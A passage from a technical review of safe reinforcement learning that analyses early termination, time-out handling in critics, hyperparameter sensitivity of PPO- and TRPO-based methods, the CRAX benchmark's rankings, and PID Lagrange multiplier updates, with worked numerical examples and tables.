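where |S| counts all states and |S_C| the forbidden ones. With 100 states and 40 of them forbidden, the factor is 100/61, or about 1.6. Safety Gym robots can drive out of hazards and have a continuous range of states, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

In their experiments, the team used a stricter rule than the one in the definition. They set the limit to zero during training, so the first cost ended the episode, even on tasks with a nominal limit of 25 or 50. On a car navigation task, they compared this rule with an agent that could observe its remaining budget and time. The stricter rule gave lower cost and higher reward. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of the formulation, but they report it as learning curves for a single task.

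Their main comparison changes much more at once. In a maze with lava, the new method succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on an easy layout and 8 of 10 on a hard one, while PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in 3 and 1. But the new method also had the recurrent summary network and was built on TD3, which reuses old experience. TD3 without the summary network succeeded in only 2 of 10 runs on each layout, so early termination alone may not explain the gain. The team's Safety Gym experiments also lasted only about 1 million steps, a tenth of the length that Ray and colleagues used for Point and Car, and such short training favours a method that reuses its data.

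Early termination ends an episode at the agent's first mistake, so the agent sees only a small area around its starting point. The summary network addresses this limitation. Sun's group found that the network helped much more when every episode began in the same place than when the starts were random.

The final reward r_e is a hand-picked penalty, which constrained reinforcement learning was supposed to avoid. On PointGoal, CarGoal and Point-Gather, lower values of r_e gave lower cost but also lower return. The team used −10 in the maze and −1 elsewhere. In the maze, an agent loses 0.1 per step for up to 32 steps, so it loses 3.2 if it never finds the goal. With r_e = −1, walking straight into the lava could therefore have given a higher return than wandering, and −10 removes that incentive.

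Ending an episode at the first cost can also make a task impossible. In a counterexample from the paper, the agent starts inside a ring of costly ground and has a budget of 1, so it may cross the ring once. If every training episode ends at the first cost, the agent never learns what to do outside the ring.

OmniSafe's PPOEarlyTerminated and TRPOEarlyTerminated cite Sun's paper, but they appear to stop an episode only when its total cost reaches the limit. This rule is close to the paper's formal definition but very different from the one used in its experiments.

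A rough calculation shows how much such a cut-off can achieve without any safety training. On PointGoal2, unconstrained PPO earns a reward of 25.49 at a cost of 159.28. If reward and cost accumulate evenly over an episode, PPO reaches a cost of 25 after about 157 steps, having earned a reward of 4.0. The table repeats this calculation for the five tasks on which PPOEarlyTerminated has a cost of exactly 25.00.

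| Task | Unconstrained PPO, stopped at cost 25 (estimated return) | PPOEarlyTerminated (return) | PPO-Lagrangian (return / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 3.8 | 6.59 | 1.58 / 13.82 |
| CarButton1 | 1.2 | 4.47 | 0.33 / 55.50 |
| CarButton2 | 1.7 | 4.86 | 0.76 / 47.86 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.0 | 6.09 | 1.98 / 41.20 |
| PointButton2 | 3.9 | 6.94 | 0.93 / 33.72 |

On all five tasks, an agent with no safety training and a cut-off would beat PPO-Lagrangian on return and keep its cost at 25. PPOEarlyTerminated does better still, so training with the cut-off helped. A fair comparison of PPOEarlyTerminated with PPO-Lagrangian would run both for full episodes without the cut-off.

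### Ending the episode at a fall

Many walking tasks end when the robot falls. To isolate the effect of this rule on learning, Sun and colleagues trained TD3, with and without the summary network, on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, and either ended the episode at a fall or let it continue. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright from the training reward, because without early endings every episode would collect the full bonus. Both versions learned to move on all three tasks when episodes ended at a fall, but neither succeeded on any when episodes continued. Falling was the only violation in these tasks, and a good walker avoids it anyway, so the experiment shows that early endings help an agent learn to walk but not that they help it meet a binding cost limit.

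When the cost measures something other than falling, such as speeding, a fall can distort the measurement by ending the episode early. If a robot incurs a cost of 0.05 per step, a full episode of 1,000 steps has a total cost of 50, which exceeds a limit of 25. If the robot falls at step 400, the total is only 20, which meets the limit even though the robot drove just as unsafely before falling. If a fraction p of episodes ends this way and the rest run in full, the average cost is 50 − 30p, which meets the limit when at least five-sixths of episodes end in a fall.

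A Lagrangian method can even reward falling. If the robot earns 1 per step, each further step is worth 1 − 0.05λ. This is negative once λ exceeds 20, so the objective then favours ending the episode. With a cost of 50, a limit of 25 and the basic update rule at a rate of 0.035, λ would pass 20 after 23 updates. This calculation uses unscaled advantages and ignores other ways the robot could reduce its cost, such as slowing down.

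Average episode length helps to detect the problem. OmniSafe records it alongside return and cost but omits it from its results table. In that table, unconstrained TRPO has a cost of 448 on Hopper and 914 on Walker2d. Without the lengths, a reader cannot tell whether the Hopper robot broke the speed limit less often or fell sooner. Cost per step would distinguish these two cases. In Safety Gym, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, total cost and cost per step always rank policies the same way.

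### Stopping at a time limit

OmniSafe's *Adapter* documentation describes two flags for each step, "terminated" for an episode that has ended, such as when a robot falls, and "truncated" for one that the time limit has cut off. No further reward or cost can follow termination, but a truncated episode could have continued.

The critic needs a different training target in each case. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for tasks that would continue without the time limit. Applied to cost, it is

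target = c, if the episode has really ended

target = c + γV_C(s′), otherwise, including at a time-out

where s′ is the next state. For a robot that steadily incurs 0.05 cost per step, the correct prediction with γ = 0.99 is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. After a fall the target is 0.05. After a time-out it is 0.05 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.

If a program treats the time-out as a real ending, the critic's target for future cost falls toward zero near the end of the episode. Fifty steps before the end, the target is about 2 instead of 5. Most critics don't observe the time, so they learn an average of the conflicting targets. In this example, the average is about 4.5 with 1,000-step episodes, an error of 10%, and about 2.9 with 200-step episodes, an error of 43%. An error that is the same in every state mostly cancels out of the advantages, so the inconsistent targets may do more harm than the average error.

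OmniSafe follows Pardo's rule for both critics. It uses zero after a termination and the critic's prediction after a time-out or at the end of a batch. The simulator restarts automatically after a time-out, so the code has to fetch the old episode's final observation. If it used the current observation, it would add the predicted cost of a new episode in a different layout.

When a violation ends an episode early, the program has to record a true termination rather than a time-out. If it recorded a time-out, the learner would add the reward the agent could have earned by continuing, which would remove most of the penalty for the violation.

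Pardo and colleagues tested their rule with PPO on unconstrained tasks, using the same ten seeds for every comparison. Treating time-outs correctly let a Hopper agent trained on 200-step episodes hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The experiment isolates the effect of time-out handling, but only for reward. The same equation applies to cost, but the result does not show how much correct handling would reduce constraint violations.

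For tasks whose objective stops at the time limit, they instead recommend setting the final value to zero and letting the agent observe the remaining time. A plain cost total over exactly 1,000 steps is such an objective, so OmniSafe measures a time-limited quantity but trains its critics as if the task continued. This is reasonable if researchers want a robot that stays safe after step 1,000.

Setting γ = 1 for cost would make the critic predict the undiscounted total, but it could also make learning unstable. Pardo's group compared PPO with and without the remaining time in its observations on 19 control tasks. Without the remaining time, PPO often started equally well but levelled off earlier at γ = 0.99, and often diverged drastically at γ = 1. These experiments again used reward, but a cost critic would be trained on the same kind of conflicting targets.

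Letting the agent observe the remaining time would address that conflict and allow the critic to predict the total that the limit applies to. It would also give the agent a reason to behave differently near the end of an episode. Pardo's time-aware Hopper learned to throw itself forward in its last moments to gain distance, since falling no longer mattered. A time-aware safe agent with part of its cost budget left could learn to drive straight through the hazards in its final steps.

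## Controlled experiments on PPO and TRPO settings

A controlled experiment measures how much a single setting changes a score. The experimenter changes only that setting, trains again with several seeds and compares the results. If the difference is large relative to the spread between seeds, the setting probably caused it.

The result of changing one setting holds only for the values at which the other settings were fixed. If two settings interact, the effect of one depends on the value of the other, so researchers who change one setting at a time can miss the effect or attribute it to the wrong setting.

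### Interactions between settings

In *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice*, Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues (2020) trained PPO on six simulated control tasks with ten seeds each and tested two common additions, advantage normalisation and a learning rate that decreases steadily during training. On some tasks, PPO learned nothing unless it had both. An experimenter who added them one at a time to plain PPO would conclude that neither matters on those tasks, while one who removed them one at a time from the full program would conclude that each is essential.

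Their measurements of how much the policy changed per update suggest why. The shrinking learning rate reduced the average change but left occasional spikes. Advantage normalisation removed the spikes, but the average stayed high. Only the combination kept the changes small throughout.

Network size can also interact with other settings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained PPO to make a one-legged robot hop. Its return was 2,790 with two hidden layers of 64 units each, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. The larger network's updates changed the policy about 34 times as much, measured by KL divergence. They suggested that a large network may need a different clip range or learning rate, so the low return may be due more to those settings than to the network's size.

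Testing every combination of settings would reveal all interactions, but the number of combinations grows quickly as settings are added. For five settings with three values each, changing one setting at a time from a common base requires 11 configurations, while testing every combination requires 3⁵ = 243.

### Results from unconstrained learning

Most of the early evidence comes from tasks without a cost limit. Henderson's group ran three public versions of TRPO with the same hyperparameters on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. The average returns over five seeds were 1,939, 834 and 205. The version with the lowest return on HalfCheetah had the highest on the hopping task, so no version was best on both tasks. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) describes how papers often leave out hyperparameters and so report different baseline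 scores for the same algorithm.

Differences between codebases show that implementation details matter but don't identify which ones. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) separated PPO's central idea from the code-level details that usually accompany it, such as reward scaling and a shrinking learning rate. They trained PPO and TRPO with and without these details and averaged over at least 80 agents for each reported mean.

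| Return | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, without the details | 2,043 | 2,791 | 586 |
| PPO, without the details | 2,142 | 2,735 | 674 |
| TRPO, with the details | 2,466 | 3,050 | 1,030 |
| PPO, with the details | 2,513 | 3,292 | 806 |

Standard PPO scores 470 points higher than standard TRPO on Hopper, and most of that gap comes from implementation details rather than the update rule. Switching from TRPO's update to PPO's first adds 99 points, and the details then add the other 371, or 79% of the gap. When the details are added before the update is switched, they account for 90% of the gap.

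On Humanoid, the same calculation gives no clear answer, because the details add 132 to PPO's reward but 444 to TRPO's. TRPO with the details also beats standard PPO by 224. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two updates has no significant effect, but their confidence intervals for Humanoid do not overlap. Unequal tuning may have contributed to the difference, since the team searched over the details for TRPO but used a fixed set from OpenAI's code for PPO.

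They also removed PPO's clipping and found that a retuned version often did about as well, scoring 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. Retuning made this version's policy learning rates five to eight times smaller. The smaller steps probably replaced some of the clipping's effect, so removing it at the original learning rate could have given a much worse result.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) used a design that allows for interactions between choices. They studied over 50 choices by training more than 250,000 agents on five locomotion tasks. Varying everything at random mostly produced agents that learned nothing, so they grouped related choices, drew random combinations within one group and held the rest at a good base configuration. They also included the learning rate in every group because it was likely to interact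 with many choices.

Papers rarely mention how they initialize the policy's last layer, but starting it with smaller weights raised performance on Humanoid by 66%, one of the largest effects found. Clip ranges of 0.2 and 0.3 worked reasonably well on all five tasks, though 0.1 or 0.5 was better on some. An entropy bonus, which keeps actions random, brought no significant benefit except on HalfCheetah.

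These findings may not carry over to constrained tasks. A safe agent also has a cost critic and a changing multiplier, and it may have to give up a high-reward behaviour and find another. A setting that hardly matters when a robot learns to run could matter more when the robot must also satisfy a constraint.

### Batch size in two Safety-Gymnasium tasks

In *Safety First*, a student project at Carleton College, Bradie, Haas and colleagues varied OmniSafe's settings on CarGoal2 and a humanoid velocity task. The number of steps collected before each policy update mattered most. On CarGoal2 with a cost limit of 100, they compared 10,000 updates of 1,024 steps with 500 updates of 20,000 steps, each totaling about 10 million steps. The larger batches raised returns from below 5 to about 10 for PPO-Lagrangian and to between 10 and 25 for TRPO-Lagrangian. This was the first time in the project that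 the TRPO-based method was ahead of the PPO-based one.

A batch of 1,024 steps contains only one complete episode, so its average cost is very noisy. Larger batches reduce this noise, but here they also meant a twentieth as many multiplier updates, and either change could have helped. Most of the project's experiments used a single seed, so the reversal is only a lead to follow up.

### CRAX and its ranking

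*CRAX*, published in June 2026 by a group at Eindhoven University of Technology, made larger experiments practical. It runs simulation and training on a graphics processor (GPU), and its simulator reaches 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium on three comparable tasks. Its eight tasks each have three difficulty levels. In three tasks, a robot reaches goals, pushes a block or drives in a circle. In four, a walking robot must limit its speed, its height or where it steps, and in the last, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target.

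The developers compared seven safe methods with unconstrained PPO, training each for 500 million steps with ten seeds. A method wins if it has the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25. Over the eight tasks and three levels, the results were:

| Method | Wins out of 24 | Cost below 25 |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
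| PPO, unconstrained | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté version of PPO | 1 | 25% |

PPO-Lagrangian seems to be the cautious choice, since it usually stays within the limit but seldom achieves the highest reward. *CRAX* similarly describes it as the safest method but one that fails to reach high rewards.

Some of the wins are very narrow. P3O won the hardest level of the leg-lifting task with a reward of 0.1, while every other safe method had 0.0. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 but had a cost of 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian won with 34.3.

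All of these results also use the same hyperparameters, taken from the PPO program in Brax, an earlier GPU simulator. The developers state that these defaults were tuned for unconstrained locomotion. The defaults include a clip range of 0.3 and an entropy coefficient (the weight of the entropy bonus) of 0.005.

### The sweep of shared settings

The developers then changed these hyperparameters one at a time for four of the methods. They tested the easiest level of three tasks, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run. The effects were largest on Point Push, in which a robot pushes a block to a goal without entering hazards. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

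| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | P3O | PPO with PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base settings | 25.3 / 24.6 | 50.3 / 24.2 | 34.0 / 25.3 | 31.4 / 25.2 |
| Clip range 0.2 | 74.7 / 25.1 | — | 66.7 / 25.4 | 75.3 / 24.9 |
| Clip range 0.1 | 81.2 / 24.9 | — | 82.1 / 25.9 | 81.4 / 25.1 |
| No entropy bonus | 4.7 / 24.6 | 53.5 / 26.4 | 9.8 / 24.6 | 4.0 / 21.1 |
| Entropy coefficient 0.02 | 70.1 / 25.0 | 29.3 / 24.8 | 74.5 / 25.7 | 69.7 / 24.9 |
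| Learning rate 0.0001 | 10.1 / 24.7 | 49.8 / 24.6 | 20.9 / 25.8 | 8.5 / 25.0 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 51.4 / 25.1 | 47.7 / 24.9 | 60.2 / 25.3 | 58.4 / 24.7 |

Lowering PPO-Lagrangian's clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 more than triples its reward, from 25.3 to 81.2, and leaves its cost almost unchanged. PPO-Lagrangian's reward is half that of FOCOPS when both use their base settings. With the lower clip range, it is 61% higher than FOCOPS's reward at base settings.

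This gain is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only three seeds and the large variation between runs on Point Push. The reward rises when the value drops from 0.3 to 0.2 and again when it drops to 0.1, and all three PPO-based methods show this pattern. The developers also ran the base settings in two other experiments of 500 million steps, where PPO-Lagrangian scored 32.1 and 26.6 and FOCOPS scored 52.8 and 64.3, all well below the score of 81.2.

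With a clip range of 0.1, the three PPO-based methods earn rewards between 81.2 and 82.1. Changing the clip range therefore shifts each method's reward by about 50, while changing how the program handles the constraint shifts it by less than 1. A paper that introduced one of these methods with a clip range of 0.1 and compared it with another at 0.3 would report a large improvement unrelated to safety.

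Unconstrained PPO also scored low on Point Push at the base settings, earning a reward of 64.5 with a cost of 227.7. PPO-Lagrangian earned more at the lower clip range while staying within the cost limit. A constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, so unconstrained PPO must have been far from its own best. PPO-Lagrangian's low score at the base settings was probably due at least as much to trouble learning to push the block as to excessive caution.

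The costs in the table stay close to 25 because the multiplier keeps adjusting until the cost reaches the limit. With poor settings, the agent earns little reward at about the permitted cost. P3O has no such multiplier and was less dependable on the arm task, Reacher Reach, where its cost was 32.2 at the base settings and 22.1 with a clip range of 0.1. Changing the clip range, which is unrelated to the constraint, was therefore enough to change whether P3O counted as safe on that task.

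### Why FOCOPS has no clip range

P3O depends on the clip because it adds its penalty to PPO's clipped objective. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses a normalised version of the method, which *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced. Without the normalisation, the objective is

maximise L_R − κ max(0, L_C + (1 − γ)(J_C − d))

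L_R and L_C are PPO's clipped objectives for the reward and cost advantages, and κ sets the size of the penalty. Changing the clip range changes both objectives.

FOCOPS, introduced in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), computes an ideal new policy and then fits the network to it. In the form given in *CSPO*, with λ again as the weight on cost, the ideal policy is

π*(a|s) = π_k(a|s) exp[(A_r − λA_c) / τ] / Z(s)

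where π_k is the current policy and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The number τ controls how far π* moves from the current policy. If an action has a combined advantage A_r − λA_c of 0.3, then setting τ = 1.5 multiplies its probability by e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 before the division by Z(s), and setting τ = 0.5 multiplies it by e^0.6 ≈ 1.82. Because τ limits the policy update, as the clip does in PPO, FOCOPS has no clip range to set.

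*CRAX* tested τ, which it calls the KL coefficient, in a separate sweep of 500 million steps. On Point Push, FOCOPS earned 36.0 with τ = 5, 52.8 with the base value of 1.5, and 71.2 with 0.5. FOCOPS therefore did better when it could change the policy more per update, whereas the PPO-based methods did better with a tighter clip, which restricts updates more.

### Entropy and the easier task

The entropy coefficient also affects the methods in opposite ways. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 on Point Push nearly triples PPO-Lagrangian's reward but cuts FOCOPS's from 50.3 to 29.3. With no entropy bonus for either method, FOCOPS earns 11 times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, although its cost of 26.4 is slightly over the limit. With a coefficient of 0.02 for both, PPO-Lagrangian earns more than twice as much as FOCOPS.

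At the base settings, PPO-Lagrangian may lose its randomness before it discovers how to push the block. A larger entropy bonus counteracts this directly, and a tighter clip might do so by slowing policy changes. Combining them should add little if both fix the same problem, but could work much better than either alone if they fix different ones. The sweep can't distinguish these cases because it never changed both settings at once.

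Point Goal is much less sensitive to the shared settings. Across the sweep, the four methods' rewards stay between 26.2 and 37.4. Lowering the clip range to 0.1 raises PPO-Lagrangian's reward by 10%, from 33.9 to 37.2. Unconstrained PPO already earns 36.6 with the default settings, so there may be little left to gain. Testing only Point Goal would have understated how much these settings can matter.

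Even this small gain affects the comparison, since FOCOPS led PPO-Lagrangian on Point Goal by only 2.9 at the base settings.

The sweep does not overturn the whole ranking. It covers only the easiest levels, and with a score of 81.2, PPO-Lagrangian would take one win from FOCOPS, leaving PPO-Lagrangian with three wins and FOCOPS with five. FOCOPS also won the two harder levels of Point Push, but nobody has published results for those levels with a lower clip range. Most of P3O's wins came on walking tasks, which the sweep left out.

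### Equal tuning budgets

Giving each method an equal tuning budget is fairer than giving every method the same settings. Each method gets the same number of configurations to try, and the experimenter picks the best one for each by the same rule, such as the highest reward among those within the cost limit. Using the same settings keeps the shared part of the program constant, but the entropy results show that a setting can suit one method and harm another, so the choice of a common value influences which method wins.

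The published sweeps allow a rough version of this comparison. CRAX's developers tried 13 configurations each of PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, counting changes both to shared settings and to each method's own settings, such as the multiplier's learning rate. The table compares each method's reward at the base settings with its best reward at a cost below 25.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, base | FOCOPS, base | PPO-Lagrangian, best of 13 | FOCOPS, best of 13 |
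|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 33.9 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| Point Push | 25.3 | 50.3 | 81.2 | 71.2 |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 | 112.9 | 117.3 | 131.0 |

At the base settings, FOCOPS leads PPO-Lagrangian on all three tasks, by a factor of about three on Reacher Reach. With equal tuning, the two are level on Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian leads by 14% on Point Push, and FOCOPS leads by 12% on Reacher Reach. The comparison slightly favours FOCOPS because its best scores on Point Push and Reacher Reach come from runs of 500 million steps, compared with 300 million for PPO-Lagrangian.

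As in Gronauer's search, these best scores are somewhat optimistic, because the same runs were used to select each configuration and to score it. A proper test would rerun each chosen configuration with fresh seeds. It would also test wider ranges, because PPO-Lagrangian's best clip range, entropy coefficient and learning rate on Point Push are all at the edge of the values tested, and better ones may lie beyond.

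The number of configurations tried also matters. Andrychowicz and colleagues scored each choice by the 95th percentile of the random configurations that contained it, roughly the best score a person could expect from trying 20 of them. A paper could report the best score after 1, 5 and 20 configurations, which would show how well a method performs after tuning and how much tuning it needs. A method with many settings is harder to tune in 20 attempts, but anyone using it would face the same difficulty.

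Such a study is now feasible. Testing 20 configurations of each of seven methods on eight tasks with three seeds takes 3,360 runs. *CRAX* reports that PPO trains at 621,000 steps per second on Reacher Reach, so 300 million steps take about eight minutes. At that speed, the study would take about 19 days on one GPU, though the more complex robots would run more slowly.

Some comparisons have unequal budgets because they tune one method and leave another untuned, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* did with CPO.

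### The case for judging methods at their defaults

One could object that a good method should not need this much tuning. When someone trains a real robot, every failed configuration takes time and may cause damage, and there may be no accurate simulator in which to search for better settings. For that person, performance at the base settings is the relevant test. Henderson and colleagues made a related argument when they called for algorithms that adapt their own hyperparameters, and *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats sensitivity as a property to measure in its own right.

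The objection does favour FOCOPS, whose reward on Point Push stayed between 29.3 and 53.5 throughout the sweep of shared settings, while PPO-Lagrangian's ranged from 4.7 to 81.2. Someone who had to choose a configuration without testing it would do better with FOCOPS. However, FOCOPS can still do badly with some settings. Without an entropy bonus, its reward on Reacher Reach fell from 112.9 to 22.8.

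But how well PPO-Lagrangian works at its defaults depends partly on the library that supplies them, which in this ranking is Brax. A clip range of 0.2 is at least as natural a default, since Engstrom and colleagues' search led them to choose it for standard PPO on all three of their tasks. With that one change and no tuning on the task, PPO-Lagrangian scores 74.7 on Point Push, well ahead of FOCOPS at its base settings. On Reacher Reach, it scores 70.4 and remains behind FOCOPS.

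A fairer test of defaults would tune each method on some tasks, with equal tuning budgets, and then use the chosen configuration unchanged on others. A clip range of 0.1 is an obvious candidate for the three PPO-based methods, since it raised the reward of each on all three tasks in the sweep. Four of CRAX's remaining five tasks involve walking robots, which are much closer to the locomotion tasks for which 0.3 was tuned. If 0.1 also did better there, there would be little reason to keep 0.3 as the default. If it did worse, no single clip range would suit the whole benchmark, and any ranking with a fixed value would partly reflect the mix of tasks.

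## Controlled experiments on the Lagrange multiplier

Researchers disagree about how much the settings of the Lagrange multiplier λ matter. In one set of experiments, cutting one setting to a tenth of its value more than tripled the average cost. In another, changing a different setting by a factor of one hundred barely changed the cost.

### Why the basic update oscillates

The basic update makes λ a running total of past violations, so λ peaks just as the cost falls to the limit, and the agent then becomes too cautious.

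A simple model shows the pattern. Suppose the cost holds steady at λ = 1 and otherwise changes by 10 × (1 − λ) per update. The limit is 25, the multiplier's learning rate η is 0.02, and training starts with a cost of 45 and λ = 1:

| Update | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.90 | 1.39 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Cost | 45.0 | 41.0 | 24.8 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 25.5 | 41.4 | 44.8 |

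After 14 updates the cost is back near 45, and the cycle repeats. The Lagrange multiplier λ peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same lag when they trained the four-legged Doggo robot. They recognised the lag as a sign of badly tuned integral control, in which a controller reacts to accumulated error.

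Their explanation builds on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which treats training as continuous motion. If x stands for the policy's parameters and g for the excess cost J_C − d, then

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0

where the dots mark rates of change. This is the equation of a spring with friction. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, with a strength set by the multiplier's learning rate α, and the matrix A supplies the friction. A depends on how sharply the reward and cost curve as the parameters change, which the experimenter doesn't control. If it supplies little friction, the cost swings around the limit for a long time.

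### The PID rule

Stooke and colleagues replaced the running total with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in industrial control. At each update it computes

Δ = J_C − d

I = max(0, previous I + Δ)

∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The three constants K are called gains. The integral term, K_I I, is the basic update. It can't be removed because the other terms are zero when the cost stays constant at the limit, where λ usually still needs to be positive.

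The proportional term responds to the current violation and shrinks as soon as the cost falls. In the spring equation, it adds a multiple of ∇g∇gᵀ to A, which can never reduce the friction. In the model above, a proportional gain of 0.05 raises λ to 2.4 at the first update. The cost then reaches a minimum of 18.5 instead of 4.9, and it stays within 1 of the limit from the ninth update.

The derivative term responds to a rising cost, even before the cost reaches the limit. It has no effect when the cost falls, so it doesn't slow the recovery.

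Cost estimates are noisy, so the team smoothed the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages and measured the rise in cost over 15 updates instead of one. A full PID multiplier therefore has at least six settings: three gains, two smoothing factors and a delay.

The paper also rescales the gradients in two ways. One is the division by 1 + λ that several libraries have since adopted. The team applied it to the basic update as well, so it can't explain the difference between the two rules. The other, which is optional, multiplies the cost gradient by

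β = |∇J_R| / |∇J_C|

If the reward gradient has length 4 and the cost gradient has length 0.5, β is 8, and the two gradients contribute equally to the policy update when λ = 1.

### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1 on four Safety Gym tasks. For each, they varied K_I over several powers of ten, with four runs per setting. The cost limits were 25 on PointGoal1, 50 on CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2, and 200 on DoggoButton1. They summed the excess cost over all training iterations, so violations during learning count as well as those at the end.

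On DoggoGoal2, the basic update oscillated when K_I was low. Raising K_I removed the oscillations but reduced the return. With a proportional term, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and the return stayed fairly high until K_I reached about 0.1, a roughly 1,000-fold range. On all four tasks, the proportional term reduced total violations for K_I below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated.

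A 40-million-step comparison on DoggoButton1 suggests why a high K_I lowers the return. With K_I at 0.1 and no proportional term, λ jumped between extremes, so training alternated between optimizing almost entirely for cost and almost entirely for reward. With K_I at 0.001 and a proportional term, λ was steadier and the agent could improve its reward at every iteration.

The evidence for the derivative term is more limited and consists of learning curves on three tasks. The term removed an overshoot on DoggoButton1. On PointGoal1, it slowed the rise in cost after the team raised the limit from 10 to 35 partway through training.

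The team tested gradient rescaling by multiplying PointGoal1's rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without β, a tenfold increase in reward had the same effect as dividing the gains by ten. With β, the learning curves were nearly identical at all three scales.

### Evidence that the settings matter

In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested methods that learn from stored experience on six tasks, ranging from a speed-limited ant to simulated driving. With the basic update, raising the multiplier's learning rate could degrade performance dramatically, especially in a method whose network predicts a separate λ for each state. They advise keeping this rate far below the policy's learning rate.

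That advice is hard to apply to PPO-Lagrangian because the learning rates of the multiplier and the policy have different units, and PPO takes several policy steps for each multiplier update (eight in Stooke's runs). The 2022 study also aimed for almost no cost, which leaves much less room for error than allowing an average cost of 25 per episode. Stooke's group points out that convergence proofs often require a slow multiplier, but that with one, many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

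Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group, make the strongest claim of sensitivity in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. They trained PPO with OmniSafe's PID multiplier for 4 million steps and changed only the derivative gain. The cost limit was 25, and the reported costs are averages over all of training.

| K_D | CarPush, average cost | CarPush, episodes over the limit | CarButton, average cost |
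|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.28 | 50.55% | 114.33 |
| 0.1 | 46.81 | 66.00% | 68.29 |
| 0.01 (default) | 34.67 | 67.28% | 89.72 |
| 0.001 | 121.45 | 99.80% | — |

The authors conclude that PID methods are highly sensitive to K_D, but neither task shows a steady trend as K_D changes, and the table does not report seeds or spread. The table probably shows one run per setting, because each violation rate matches a whole number of episodes out of 4,000, the number in a single run (for example, 99.80% is 3,992 episodes).

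On CarButton, chance could easily produce the whole range, since five seeds at the default gain gave a cost of 68.95 ± 47.94 elsewhere in the paper. On CarPush, five seeds at that gain gave 33.74 ± 3.88, so a cost of 121.45 is far outside the usual spread, though five seeds can miss an occasional failed run.

The small size of the derivative term is another reason for doubt. If the cost rises by 10, a K_D of 0.01 adds 0.1 to λ and a K_D of 0.001 adds 0.01, a difference of 0.09. In the failed run, the cost exceeded the limit by 96 on average. With K_P = 0.1, the proportional term alone would supply a λ of 9.6, which puts about 90% of the weight on cost, and the integral term would add almost 1 more per update. The agent therefore had a strong incentive to reduce cost. Its return was −0.02, so it wasn't pushing the box successfully either. A policy or cost critic that failed to learn seems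 a more likely cause than the smaller derivative term.

The basic update has no derivative term at all, and in another of the paper's sensitivity tests its average cost on CarPush was 25.90.

### CRAX's sweep of the multiplier

*CRAX* also reports a sweep of the multiplier's settings on the same three tasks as its sweep of shared settings, but with 500 million steps per run. Each cell gives reward and then cost over three seeds.

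| Setting | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, rate 3 (base) | 34.5 / 24.5 | 32.1 / 25.2 | 56.8 / 24.0 |
| Rate 10 | 34.4 / 24.9 | 39.4 / 25.1 | 50.7 / 22.3 |
| Rate 30 | 34.1 / 25.0 | 23.7 / 24.9 | 40.6 / 28.3 |
| PID, K_P = 10, K_I = 0.01 (base) | 34.6 / 25.1 | 20.8 / 25.2 | 67.9 / 24.2 |
| K_P = 1 | 34.8 / 28.3 | 37.4 / 23.5 | 81.2 / 25.4 |
| K_P = 30 | 34.2 / 25.1 | 30.1 / 25.9 | 40.5 / 23.2 |
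| K_I = 0.001 | 34.3 / 25.0 | 38.2 / 24.6 | 62.4 / 24.2 |
| K_I = 0.1 | 34.2 / 24.4 | 36.3 / 25.0 | 62.5 / 24.4 |

In 20 of the 24 cells, the cost is within 1.5 of the limit. As in the sweep of shared settings, the multiplier's feedback holds the cost near the limit. Without such feedback, a setting can matter far more. The Sauté version of PPO, which has no multiplier, discounts its remaining cost budget. Raising that discount from 0.99 to 0.999 cut its Point Goal reward from 34.6 to −0.6 and its cost from 93.6 to 0.2.

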